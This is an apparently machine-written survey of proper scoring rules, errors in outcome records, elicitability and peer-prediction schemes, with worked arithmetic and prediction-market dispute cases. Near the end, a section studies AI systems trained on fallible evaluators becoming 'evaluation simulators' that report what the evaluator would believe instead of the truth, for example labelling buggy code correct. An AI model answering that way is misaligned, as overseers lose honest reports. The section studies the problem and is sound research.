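# Limits of incentive schemes that assume an observable future outcome and expected-value maximising agents

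## How a scoring rule pays for an honest forecast, and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the observed outcome into a payment or score. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain earns one amount if it rains and another if it stays dry, and the formula fixes both amounts in advance. Her expected score is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score.

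These rules began in meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. He proposed the quadratic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Economists and psychologists later used such scores to elicit people's beliefs. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open grades its members with Brier's score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score described below.

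### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

Take a payer who wants to know how likely an event is, and a forecaster who has a view. She believes the event has probability p. She reports a number r, which may or may not equal p. Later the payer observes x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and pays her S(r, x). The payer sees r and x but never p, so the payment cannot depend on whether she told the truth. All the payer can do is choose S so that the truth is also her most profitable report. Her expected pay is

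p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

Paying a forecaster for closeness, with r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't, encourages her to exaggerate. Her expected pay is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is a straight line in r, so her best report is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. If she believes 0.75, she averages 0.625 by saying so and 0.75 by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the linear score for continuous quantities, which leads forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely. A rule that pays 1 when the outcome she called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report maximises her expected pay, but so does every other report on the same side of one half. With p = 0.75, she can report 0.51 or 0.99 and expect the same pay.

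Squaring the error removes the problem. The quadratic score pays 1 − (r − x)², which comes to 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Her expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r².

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains r, and it subtracts a square that is zero only when r = p. So her single best report is the honest one.

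With p = 0.75, an honest report pays 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it does not, for an average of 0.8125. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 in both cases. An honest forecaster therefore gives up a sure 0.75 for a gamble that pays 0.0625 more on average, and the proof assumes that she prefers the gamble.

The same expression shows that reporting p + d or p − d lowers her expected score by d², whatever p is, so an error of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01. If the payer scales the score so that a perfect forecast earns $100, misreporting by ten percentage points costs her $1 on average, and misreporting by one point costs her one cent. Honesty is strictly best, but small departures from it lose so little that a fairly weak competing motive can lead her to misreport.

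Waghmare and Ziegel note that the payer can multiply the whole score by a positive constant, or add any amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing her best report. For example, a $50 bonus for rain, paid regardless of the forecast, adds 50p to her expected pay whatever r she reports. But multiplying the score by a number that depends on the outcome does change her best report.

### The logarithmic score and the general family

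The other standard rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, gives a score of log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. Her expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so the honest report is again the only one that maximises her expected score.

The two rules weigh errors differently. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster's expected loss depends only on the size of the gap between her report and her belief. Reporting 0.001 for an event she thinks has probability 0.01 lowers her expected score by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the loss from reporting 0.65 when she believes 0.75. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the two losses are of the same order, at 0.014 and 0.023. A payer who cares about rare disasters therefore has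 reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. However, a forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, a penalty no payer can collect. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) admits infinite scores into its theory almost solely to accommodate this rule.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. The reasoning, which Frongillo and Kash use in a much more general setting, starts from the fact that for a fixed report r, the expected pay p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0) is a straight line in the belief p. On a graph with belief from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and expected pay on the vertical axis, each possible report is one such line. Its height at the left edge is the payment if the event does not happen, and its height at the right edge is the payment if it does. A forecaster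 with belief p picks the report whose line is highest at p.

The upper edge of any bundle of straight lines is a convex curve, one that sags in the middle. Here that curve, G(p), is the most a forecaster with belief p can expect to earn. A rule is proper when the line for each report r is tangent to G at p = r, touching the curve there and lying on or below it everywhere else. If she misreports, the expected earnings she loses equal the vertical gap between G and the line for her report, measured at her true belief.

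The argument also runs backwards. Start with any strictly convex curve G, draw the tangent at r, and read off the two payments where it meets the edges of the graph:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r), and S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r),

where G′ is the slope. This recipe always gives a strictly proper rule, and apart from some pathological cases with infinite scores it gives all of them. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, published a version of the result in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous proof that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities and curves with kinks, where more than one tangent fits.

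For the quadratic score, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p + p², which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5. Its tangent at p = 0.75 has height 0.4375 at p = 0 and 0.9375 at p = 1, which are the two payments worked out above. At a belief of 0.5, the tangent is at 0.6875 and the curve is at 0.75. The gap of 0.0625 is the square of 0.25, the difference between the forecast and the belief. For the logarithmic score, the curve is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

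Choosing a proper rule amounts to choosing a curve, G, and the payer can make misreports expensive in some region by bending the curve sharply there. But if G is smooth, small misreports always cost little, because a tangent stays close to its curve near the point of contact. A small error of d costs about ½G″(p)·d², where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so halving the error cuts its cost to about a quarter.

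Prediction markets can use the same payment. In Robin Hanson's 2003 market scoring rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, a trader who replaces the market's current forecast r₀ with her own forecast r receives S(r, x) − S(r₀, x) once the outcome x is known. Her report does not affect the amount subtracted, so she still does best to report honestly on any single trade.

### What the proof assumes about the outcome

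Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, observe that theorists who propose ways of eliciting probabilities also stress the strong auxiliary conditions that these procedures need. Statements of the theorem tend to compress them. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, sets out McCarthy's version as a forecasting tournament: the agent holds a belief, faces a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and "rationally" issues whichever forecast has the lowest expected penalty. Almost everything about the agent is in that one adverb, and almost everything about the outcome is in the fact that the penalty can be computed at all. Going back to

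p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)

and asking where each piece comes from brings the conditions out.

The payer must first have a value of x to put into the formula. For tomorrow's rain this is trivial. For the quality of an essay, or the chance that a policy which nobody adopted would have worked, there may never be a record, and then S(r, x) is a formula with a blank in it. (One response is to compare the forecaster's answer with other people's answers.)

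The record must also be correct. The proof multiplies S(r, 1) by p, which assumes that the payer records the event if and only if it happens. Since the payment depends on the record, a forecaster who maximises her expected payment under a strictly proper rule will report her probability that the event is recorded. If the record can be wrong, this can differ from her probability that the event happens.

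A scoring rule also assumes that the question will resolve, meaning that someone declares which outcome occurred, while the payment is still worth something to the forecaster, and equally soon whichever outcome occurs. The formula doesn't account for delay. A delay that shrinks the value of both payments in the same proportion doesn't change the ranking of reports, although the forecaster then loses even less by lying. But if one answer resolves next week and the other only after twenty years, the two payments no longer count equally.

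The payer must observe the outcome whatever the forecaster reports. Finding the best r means comparing her expected pay across all possible reports, and that comparison is valid only if she would be paid according to the outcome after any of them. Suppose a doctor estimates the chance that a patient has a disease, and the hospital runs the confirming test only when her estimate is above 0.2. If she reports 0.2 or less, she receives no score, so the expression for her expected pay holds only for reports above 0.2.

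Finally, the argument assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. It showed that r = p is the best report by minimising (r − p)² with p held fixed. But a rating agency that announces a high probability of default may scare off a firm's lenders and so raise that probability. Because p then depends on r, the term p(1 − p) is no longer constant, and the forecaster may improve her expected score with a report that pushes the probability toward 0 or 1.

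### What the proof assumes about the forecaster

Averaging the payments is valid only if the forecaster values money linearly, so that a second dollar is worth as much to her as the first. Such an agent ranks uncertain payments only by their average amount and is called an expected-value maximiser, or risk-neutral. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call scores "utilities", which can hide this assumption. If the score is the forecaster's utility, the assumption holds by definition. But when the payer hands over dollars, it becomes an empirical claim about a person, and a forecaster with a curved utility of money may well prefer the sure 0.75 to the gamble that averages 0.8125.

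The proof also assumes that she assigns the event a single definite probability p. If someone can say only that the chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, each number in that range gives a different expected pay and a different best report, and the theorem doesn't determine which she should use. Nor does it apply to a person who has a single probability in mind but does not weigh payments by it.

The scoring rule also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, so she can have no bet on the event, no client who prefers optimism and no reputation for boldness to protect. This is a demanding condition, because misreporting by d reduces her expected payment only in proportion to d², which is small when d is small. If a perfect forecast earns $100, an outside benefit of $2 is enough to make a ten-point distortion worthwhile.

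A trader's other interest can also come from the scheme's own future payments. In a market scoring rule she may be able to trade again, so what she reveals now can affect what she earns later. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that the effect depends on how the traders' signals, the private information on which they base their reports, fit together. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes as evidence about rain, since each is worth less to someone who has the other. Temperature and dew point are closer to complements, because rain is likely when the two are near each other and neither is much evidence alone. The paper proves that when signals are substitutes in a strong sense, traders rush to reveal them in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone). When signals are strong complements, traders hold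 back for as long as they can. They do so even though the scoring rule is strictly proper, because the assumption that each report is the trader's last does not hold.

### When the two outcomes count unequally

Several of these failures lead to the same piece of arithmetic. Suppose a payment counts with weight a when the event happens and with weight b when it does not, both positive. Perhaps the forecaster is a farmer predicting drought, to whom a dollar is worth more in a drought year. Perhaps the payer settles promptly after one outcome and often forgets after the other. Her objective is now

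p·a·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·b·S(r, 0).

Divide through by pa + (1 − p)b. That number is positive and does not involve r, so dividing by it cannot change which report is best. The result is

q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0), with q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is the expected score of an undistorted forecaster whose belief is q. The rule is strictly proper, so the unique best report is r = q. The derivation doesn't use the specific form of S, so the result holds for every strictly proper rule, including the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

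A farmer who believes a drought has probability 0.75, and for whom money counts double in a drought, reports 0.86 (1.5 divided by 1.75). If money counted double in the good years instead, she would report 0.6. In general, her reported odds (the probability for divided by the probability against) are her true odds multiplied by a/b, where a and b are the weights she puts on money when the event happens and when it doesn't. Equal weights cancel, so delaying payment equally in both cases doesn't change her report. A forecaster who is certain either way reports honestly as long as both weights are positive. If she is paid only when the event happens, b is zero and her best report is 1 for any belief above zero.

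The formula gives the report r directly only if the weights don't depend on r. If the forecaster's utility of money is curved, the weights do depend on r, because the value of an extra dollar varies with how much the score has already paid her. The formula is then an equation to solve for r.

Meteorologists often convert a score into a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement on a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. The usual reference is the long-run frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single forecast under the quadratic score, the skill score is 1 − (r − x)²/(c − x)², where r is the reported probability, c is the reference probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Dividing by (c − x)² weights the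 score by 1/(1 − c)² when the event happens and by 1/c² when it does not. If it rains on 30% of days, these weights are about 2 and 11. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.75 then does best to report about 0.36, which gives her an expected skill of 0.01, compared with −0.66 if she reports 0.75. The distortion shrinks when the grader computes skill over many independent forecasts at once, because no single outcome then has much effect on the denominator. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

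## Payments based on partial or mistaken evidence of the outcome

Let z be the payer's record of the outcome, equal to 1 if it shows that the event happened and 0 if it shows that it did not. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster reports m, her probability that z = 1. Whether the payer learns anything about the truth depends on how m relates to p, her probability that the event happens.

### Errors in the record

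Suppose the record misses a true event with chance e1 and shows an event that never happened with chance e0. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p then expects the record to show it with probability

m = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0.

With p = 0.8, e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.2, this comes to 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. If she reports 0.8 under the quadratic score, she loses 0.04² on average, or 16 cents when a perfect forecast earns $100. The loss is small, but the payment gives her no offsetting reason to report 0.8.

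Collecting the terms in p gives m = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p, so in this example all her reports fall between 0.2 and 0.9. Only a forecaster who believes exactly 2/3 reports her true belief, because misses and false alarms are then equally likely. With unequal weights, a forecaster who was certain still reported honestly, but here one who is sure that nothing happened reports 0.2.

Weather services face the same problem with continuous quantities, because thermometers and rain gauges err. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the thermometer adds an independent bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances add (4 + 2.25 = 6.25), so her best forecast of the reading has a standard deviation of 2.5. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states more generally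 that noise in the verification data favours more dispersed forecasts. A forecaster who describes the temperature perfectly can thus rank below one who is vaguer about it, and be paid less. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) therefore uses separate notation for the unobserved truth and the flawed verification data, and builds on a 2017 result by Ferro that such noise can make scores misleading.

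### Correcting the score when the error rates are known

A payer who knows e1 and e0 can correct for errors in the record. The simplest way is to ask for the probability of the event, convert the answer r into the matching forecast of the record, e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)r, and score that against z. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* includes a proof that a proper rule stays proper under this conversion. However, the conversion weakens the incentive. In the running example, it shrinks every misreport by a factor of 0.7 before the quadratic score squares it, so an error of d lowers the expected score by 0.49d² instead of d². The payer has to roughly double the stakes to restore the original incentive.

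Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, leave the report alone and change the payments. Borrowing a device from machine learning with mislabelled data, they pay

- [(1 − e0)·S(r, 1) − e1·S(r, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0) if the record shows the event, and
- [(1 − e1)·S(r, 0) − e0·S(r, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0) if it does not.

The subtracted terms cancel the errors on average. Under the quadratic score, a report of 0.8 would pay 0.96 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not. The corrected payments are about 1.046 when the record shows the event and 0.189 when it does not. If the event happened, the record shows it nine times in ten, so her average pay is 0.9 × 1.046 + 0.1 × 0.189 = 0.96. If it did not happen, the record shows it two times in ten, so her average pay is 0.2 × 1.046 + 0.8 × 0.189 = 0.36. In both cases she earns on average what an accurate record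 would have given her, so her best report is p again and a misreport reduces her average pay by as much as it did before.

The correction makes the payments more variable. The gap between the two payments becomes (S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)) divided by 1 − e1 − e0, which here widens it from 0.6 to about 0.86. Some payments also fall below zero, so a forecaster who reports 1 owes 0.29 if the record is 0. With both error rates at 0.45, the gap is ten times as wide as it would be with an accurate record. The added variability doesn't matter to a forecaster who maximises expected value, but it makes the scheme depend more heavily on the assumption that she does.

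The correction fails when e0 + e1 = 1, because its denominator is then zero. Liu and Chen show that this happens exactly when the record is independent of the truth. Examples are a coin toss and a record that misses 90% of events but shows an event in 10% of the cases where none occurred. The second record shows an event 10% of the time whether or not one occurred. With any such record, the forecaster reports e0 whatever she believes. If the rates add up to more than 1, the payer can reverse the record, treating a recorded event as a non-event and vice versa.

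The more common problem is that the error rates are unknown. A report of 0.76 fits a belief of 0.8 with the rates above, but it also fits a belief of 0.76 with no errors. Guessing the rates doesn't help much. Suppose the payer corrects the payments assuming that both rates are 0.1, when the false-alarm rate is really 0.2. The forecaster's best report is then (m − 0.1)/0.8. Someone who believes 0.8 reports 0.825, which may be tolerable, but someone sure that the event did not happen reports 0.125. The forecaster's own opinion of the rates matters too, because her report depends on her m. If she distrusts the record more than the payer does, the correction fails to recover her belief even if the payer is right about the rates.

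Liu and Chen propose estimating the rates from how often several other agents agree with one another across many tasks. Their method requires assumptions about those agents instead of knowledge of the record. The next section covers schemes of this kind.

### How often records are wrong, and who can tell

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rate of one automated resolver. Language-model agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later searched the web for the answers. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The automated resolver had got four of these wrong. It gave one false Yes, one false No, and answers to two questions that should have had no resolution because the data they relied on did not exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate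 of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment. Questions that people write and curate have the same problem, with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

An error rate of a few percent is encouraging, but the correction formula requires e1 and e0 separately, and the sample contains only one error of each kind, too few to estimate either rate reliably. The formula also assumes that errors are accidental and that the same two rates apply to every question. If a forecaster can tell which questions the resolver will get wrong, her m differs from question to question, and no single pair of rates will bring her reports back to p.

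Disputes on Polymarket, a platform where people trade contracts on yes-or-no questions, show how traders respond when they can tell that a payment may be based on mistaken evidence. A Yes share pays a dollar if the question resolves Yes, so a risk-neutral trader will pay at most her probability of that resolution, in dollars. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed resolutions.

One Polymarket contract asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that a regulatory filing on June 1 revealed that Strategy had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Some token holders argued for No because the announcement came after the deadline, although the contract asked when the sale occurred. Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the contract's time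 frame did not qualify. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that traders had by then staked more than $60 million on the question, and that the price of Yes fell below one cent once the dispute went to a vote. Since Strategy had already reported the sale, that price makes sense as a forecast of how the token holders would vote, not of whether the sale had occurred.

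In another case, traders bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a cease-fire, and Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, follows a trader who had bet $567 on No because he thought Hezbollah would never agree to a deal. Voters holding 87% of the UMA tokens cast decided that the truce covered Hezbollah. That vote determined the payment, so he lost, although he may have been right about Hezbollah.

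The Journal found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in nearly one in five disputes at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The ten largest holders usually cast more than half the votes. The foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost. One voter who admitted betting on disputes he helped decide argued that his stake made the outcome more accurate, because people without one spend five minutes on the research. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote.

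That last figure is the best defence of the system as a whole, and m and p are probably close for most contracts. But disputes arise over vaguely worded contracts, so a trader who reads the rules can often predict them. The distortion can also occur without manipulation. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so even a voter with no bet has a reason to vote as she expects the others to.

A tightly worded contract can still pay out on mistaken evidence. Polymarket asked whether the Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March, and its rules named one website, doge-tracker.com, as the source. The site showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but Protos reports that the figure rested on false claims by the department. Naming a source makes the record easier to predict, but if the source is wrong, traders will predict the mistaken record instead of the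 true outcome.

### Quantities that nobody ever observes

In the cases so far, the payer wanted to know a fact that might be recorded wrongly. Often the payer instead wants to know something that no single observation could reveal, such as the share of patients a drug helps. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) work out what the payer can still learn.

In the main example, a regulator asks a drug company how well a new drug works. Let θ be the fraction of the population for whom it is effective. The company has run its own trials, which it could have falsified, and has a probability distribution over θ. The regulator can run one trial of its own, on one random patient, and pay the company according to the result. One patient's result gives almost no information about θ. Yet if the company reports μ and receives 1 − (μ − x)², where x is 1 if the patient responds and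 0 if not, it maximises its expected payment by reporting its true mean estimate of θ, because that is the probability it gives to x = 1.

A payment scheme based on a trial with one patient can reveal only the probability the company assigns to that patient responding. Suppose one company is sure the drug helps exactly half the population, and another thinks it is equally likely to help everyone or no one. A regulator would want to distinguish these beliefs, but both companies give the patient a 0.5 chance of responding. Any such scheme therefore offers them the same expected pay for every possible report, so it cannot give each a strict incentive to report a different answer.

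Observing a second patient lets the regulator distinguish the company that is sure θ is one half from the company that thinks the drug is equally likely to help everyone or no one. The probability that both patients respond is the average of θ². This is 0.25 for the first company and 0.5 for the second, because both patients respond if the drug helps everyone. The regulator can ask for this probability as well and pay for it with a second quadratic score. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of the company's belief, which is 0 for the first company and 0.25 for the second. One patient is therefore enough to elicit the mean, and a second adds the variance. Each further patient adds the average of the next power of θ.

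No finite number of trials elicits the median, or the mode (the value the company thinks most likely). Suppose two companies both think θ must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with these probabilities:

| Value of θ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second company | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both companies' beliefs about θ have a mean of 0.5 and an average θ² of 0.389, so two trials cannot distinguish them, even though the first company's median and mode are both 2/3 and the second's are both 1/3. A third trial would separate these two companies. But when θ can be any number between 0 and 1, there are always other pairs of beliefs that agree on every average the trials can measure and still differ in their median or mode.

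The general theorem extends the principle from the start of this section. The payer can elicit the agent's probabilities for the data that determine the payment, and anything that can be calculated from those probabilities, but nothing else. How much the payer can elicit depends on the statistical model as well as the amount of data. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 up to an unknown total θ, and the payer will see the number of one tank drawn at random. That single number is enough to elicit the analyst's entire distribution over θ. For any whole number m, consider a quantity that equals 1 if the observed number is m or less, −m if it is m + 1, and 0 if it is higher. If there are at most m tanks, the quantity is always 1. If there are more, its average is 0, because the m low numbers contribute m/θ and the number m + 1 contributes −m/θ. Its expected value is therefore the analyst's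 probability that θ is at most m, and the payer can elicit this for every m at once.

### Data for paying and data for learning

Statisticians rank data sets by an order that David Blackwell introduced, in which A is more informative than B if one could produce B's data from A's by transforming them and adding noise. Azrieli and colleagues rank data sets by what a payer can elicit with them, and the two rankings differ. Suppose the regulator's trial returns the true result with probability 0.9 and otherwise the toss of a fair coin, so it shows a success with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ. Blackwell's order places an error-free trial above this one, and anyone trying to estimate θ should prefer it. But the two trials are equally good for eliciting the company's mean estimate, because the regulator can ask for the probability of a recorded success, subtract 0.05 and divide by 0.9.

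This is the correction for known error rates again, with both rates at 0.05. To recover a clean trial from a noisy one, the regulator has to weight some results negatively, which is possible because the weights apply to payments. Probabilities can't be negative, so a statistician can't recover the clean trial this way, and Blackwell's order therefore ranks the noisy trial lower. Like Liu and Chen's correction, the equivalence fails if the trial shows the true result half the time and the opposite result the other half. It then records a success with probability 0.5 whatever θ is, so nobody can elicit anything with it.

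However, the payments must be free to vary widely. Suppose the law forbids the regulator to take money from the company, and a report pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure on the clean trial. A company certain that the drug is useless expects to earn nothing from this report. With the noisy trial, the regulator can pay that company nothing on average, without ever charging it, only by paying zero after both results, and then no other company earns anything from the report either. The regulator can still elicit the mean by adding a constant to every payment, but it has to spend more. When payments cannot be negative, the ranking of data sets moves closer to Blackwell's.

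Azrieli and colleagues also prove that more data need not strengthen incentives. Once the payer has fixed what an honest agent with each belief earns on average, the loss from every misreport is fixed too, and observing ten patients instead of one cannot increase it. This is because the loss is the gap between the curve G from the previous section and one of its tangents, and G determines both. Extra patients do, however, let the regulator ask about more features of the company's belief.

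### Evaluators who see less than the agent

A random patient is at least a fair sample, but when the payer judges an answer by inspecting it, the record of the outcome is the payer's opinion. An agent who knows more than the payer may be able to foresee where that opinion will be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the training of AI systems. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in 2021 how developers can train a system to report honestly what it believes, even about facts the developers cannot observe. An answer counts as honest here if the system considers it the most probable, whether or not it is true.

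Suppose a system labels computer programs as correct or faulty and receives a reward of 1 whenever its label matches a human engineer's verdict. It assigns a 90% probability to a certain program containing a bug of a kind the engineer misses four times in five, and she never flags sound code. The probability that she calls the program faulty is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The honest label, "faulty", therefore has an 18% chance of earning the reward, while "correct" has an 82% chance.

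The first theorem of Friedl and colleagues generalises this. It concerns "robustly capable" systems, which give reward-maximising answers in all the conditions they meet in training. An evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, in some training condition, the best guess about her verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Under the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system is an "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever she would believe. Purely random mistakes do less harm, because a single best guess tolerates more noise than a probability. The error rates in the first example moved a report from 0.8 to 0.76, which makes the probability wrong but leaves "yes" as the better guess.

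The natural response is to train only on questions that the evaluator gets right. The second theorem, which gives the paper its title, covers this case. It assumes that she makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training procedure does not favour any robustly capable system over another, so for all the developers know it could produce any of them. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept. The same behaviour is optimal for both goals on the training questions, so developers cannot use feedback on behaviour to distinguish a system with one goal from a system with the other. The two systems first behave differently when they face a hard question that she would get wrong.

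The theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad result but does not give the probability of that result. It also depends heavily on indifference, whereas real learning algorithms find some solutions more readily than others. The theorem would not apply to developers who knew that their algorithm favoured honest systems, or to developers who could look inside the system and reward it for what it believes. Friedl and colleagues suggest the latter as a direction for research. Nobody has shown that any current method reliably does either, so the result is still a fair warning against relying on accurate feedback alone.

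The other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier than it really is. Every question is about the value of some variable, and the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables and the same names for them. The evaluator understands how the world works and makes mistakes only because she sees too little of it. The first theorem also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, and that the best answers change when conditions do.

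Friedl and colleagues explain why scoring rules do not solve this problem. A scoring rule takes the forecaster's goals as given. She wants money both before and after she meets the payer, so he only has to make honesty profitable on each question he scores, and an accurate record of those questions is enough. Training, however, shapes the system's goals, and developers need the system to answer honestly later, when no reward follows. They compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders reveal what the object is worth to them because the winner actually receives it, whereas developers want the system to answer honestly without being given anything in return.

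## Payments based on other people's answers when no outcome is observed

Peer prediction pays people based on how their answers compare with other people's, so it can be used when no outcome is observed. For example, there is no official record of whether a restaurant is good, so someone paying for honest reviews can only score each review against what other diners report. This can work because people who eat at the same restaurant learn about the same kitchen. A good meal makes a diner more confident that others ate well too, and the payer can score that expectation against another diner's answer.

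Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method for several situations in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005). A product's quality may have no objective measure, or only its owners may know how often it breaks down. A committee member who can veto an applicant controls the outcome that would test her assessment. Other outcomes arrive too late to motivate people, so some schemes for long-range questions reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

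### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

The obvious scheme is to pay people for agreeing, but it fails when one answer is likely from the start. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and users have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A user who has a bad experience still thinks the next user will have a good one with probability 0.54. If she earns a dollar for matching that user's report, she can expect to earn more by reporting "good" than by telling the truth.

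The remedy is to score a forecast instead of a match. Take another product that is good or bad with equal chance, where the chances of a good experience are 0.8 and 0.3. One good experience raises the probability that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.727, so a second user will have a good experience with probability

0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.

After a bad experience, the probability that the product is good falls to 0.222, and the same calculation gives 0.411. The payer asks each user only whether her experience was good. He treats "good" as a forecast of 0.664 that a chosen peer will also report "good", and "bad" as a forecast of 0.411. Once the peer has reported, he pays the quadratic score of that forecast:

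| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| User reports "good" | 0.887 | 0.560 |
| User reports "bad" | 0.653 | 0.831 |

Suppose the peer is honest. After a good experience, a user who says "good" earns 0.664 × 0.887 + 0.336 × 0.560 = 0.777 on average, and one who says "bad" earns 0.713. After a bad experience, "bad" earns 0.758 and "good" earns 0.694. In both cases lying lowers the average payment by 0.064, the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so honesty is an equilibrium.

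Miller and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper rule, provided that different experiences lead to different expectations about the peer. In their example, which uses the logarithmic score, a user with a bad experience scores −0.69 for reporting it honestly and −0.75 for saying "good", so she no longer gains by lying.

The payer does the calculations for users, but he needs to know what they believed before they tried the product. Under the quadratic score, a user picks whichever of the payer's two forecasts is closer to her own belief, so she reports "good" whenever she thinks the peer will do so with probability above 0.537, the midpoint. Suppose the maker's strong reputation leads users to start with a 90% belief that the product is good, while the payer still assumes 50%. After a bad experience, a user puts the chance of a good report from an honest peer at 0.66. This is closer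 to the payer's forecast for a good experience, so her best report is "good", and the payer doesn't learn that her experience was bad.

The payments must also make it worthwhile to try the product. A user who says "good" without trying it can expect a score of 0.740, while a user who tries it and reports honestly averages 0.768 across good and bad experiences. If the effort of trying it properly costs a user $1, a perfect forecast has to pay about $35 for the difference in scores to cover that.

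### Equilibria that reveal nothing

If everyone always says "good", each user earns 0.887. A user who says "bad" instead earns 0.653, so everyone saying "good" is also an equilibrium. Everyone always saying "bad" is another, and pays each user 0.831. Both equilibria pay more than honest reporting, and neither requires users to try the product.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about schemes with two agents, one task and two possible answers. Every such scheme that asks only for the agents' signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Shnayder and colleagues worry that these payments could lead people who would otherwise have told the truth to misreport.

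Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that with more agents and yes-or-no signals, the payer can generally make the truthful equilibrium pay more than every other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the payments.

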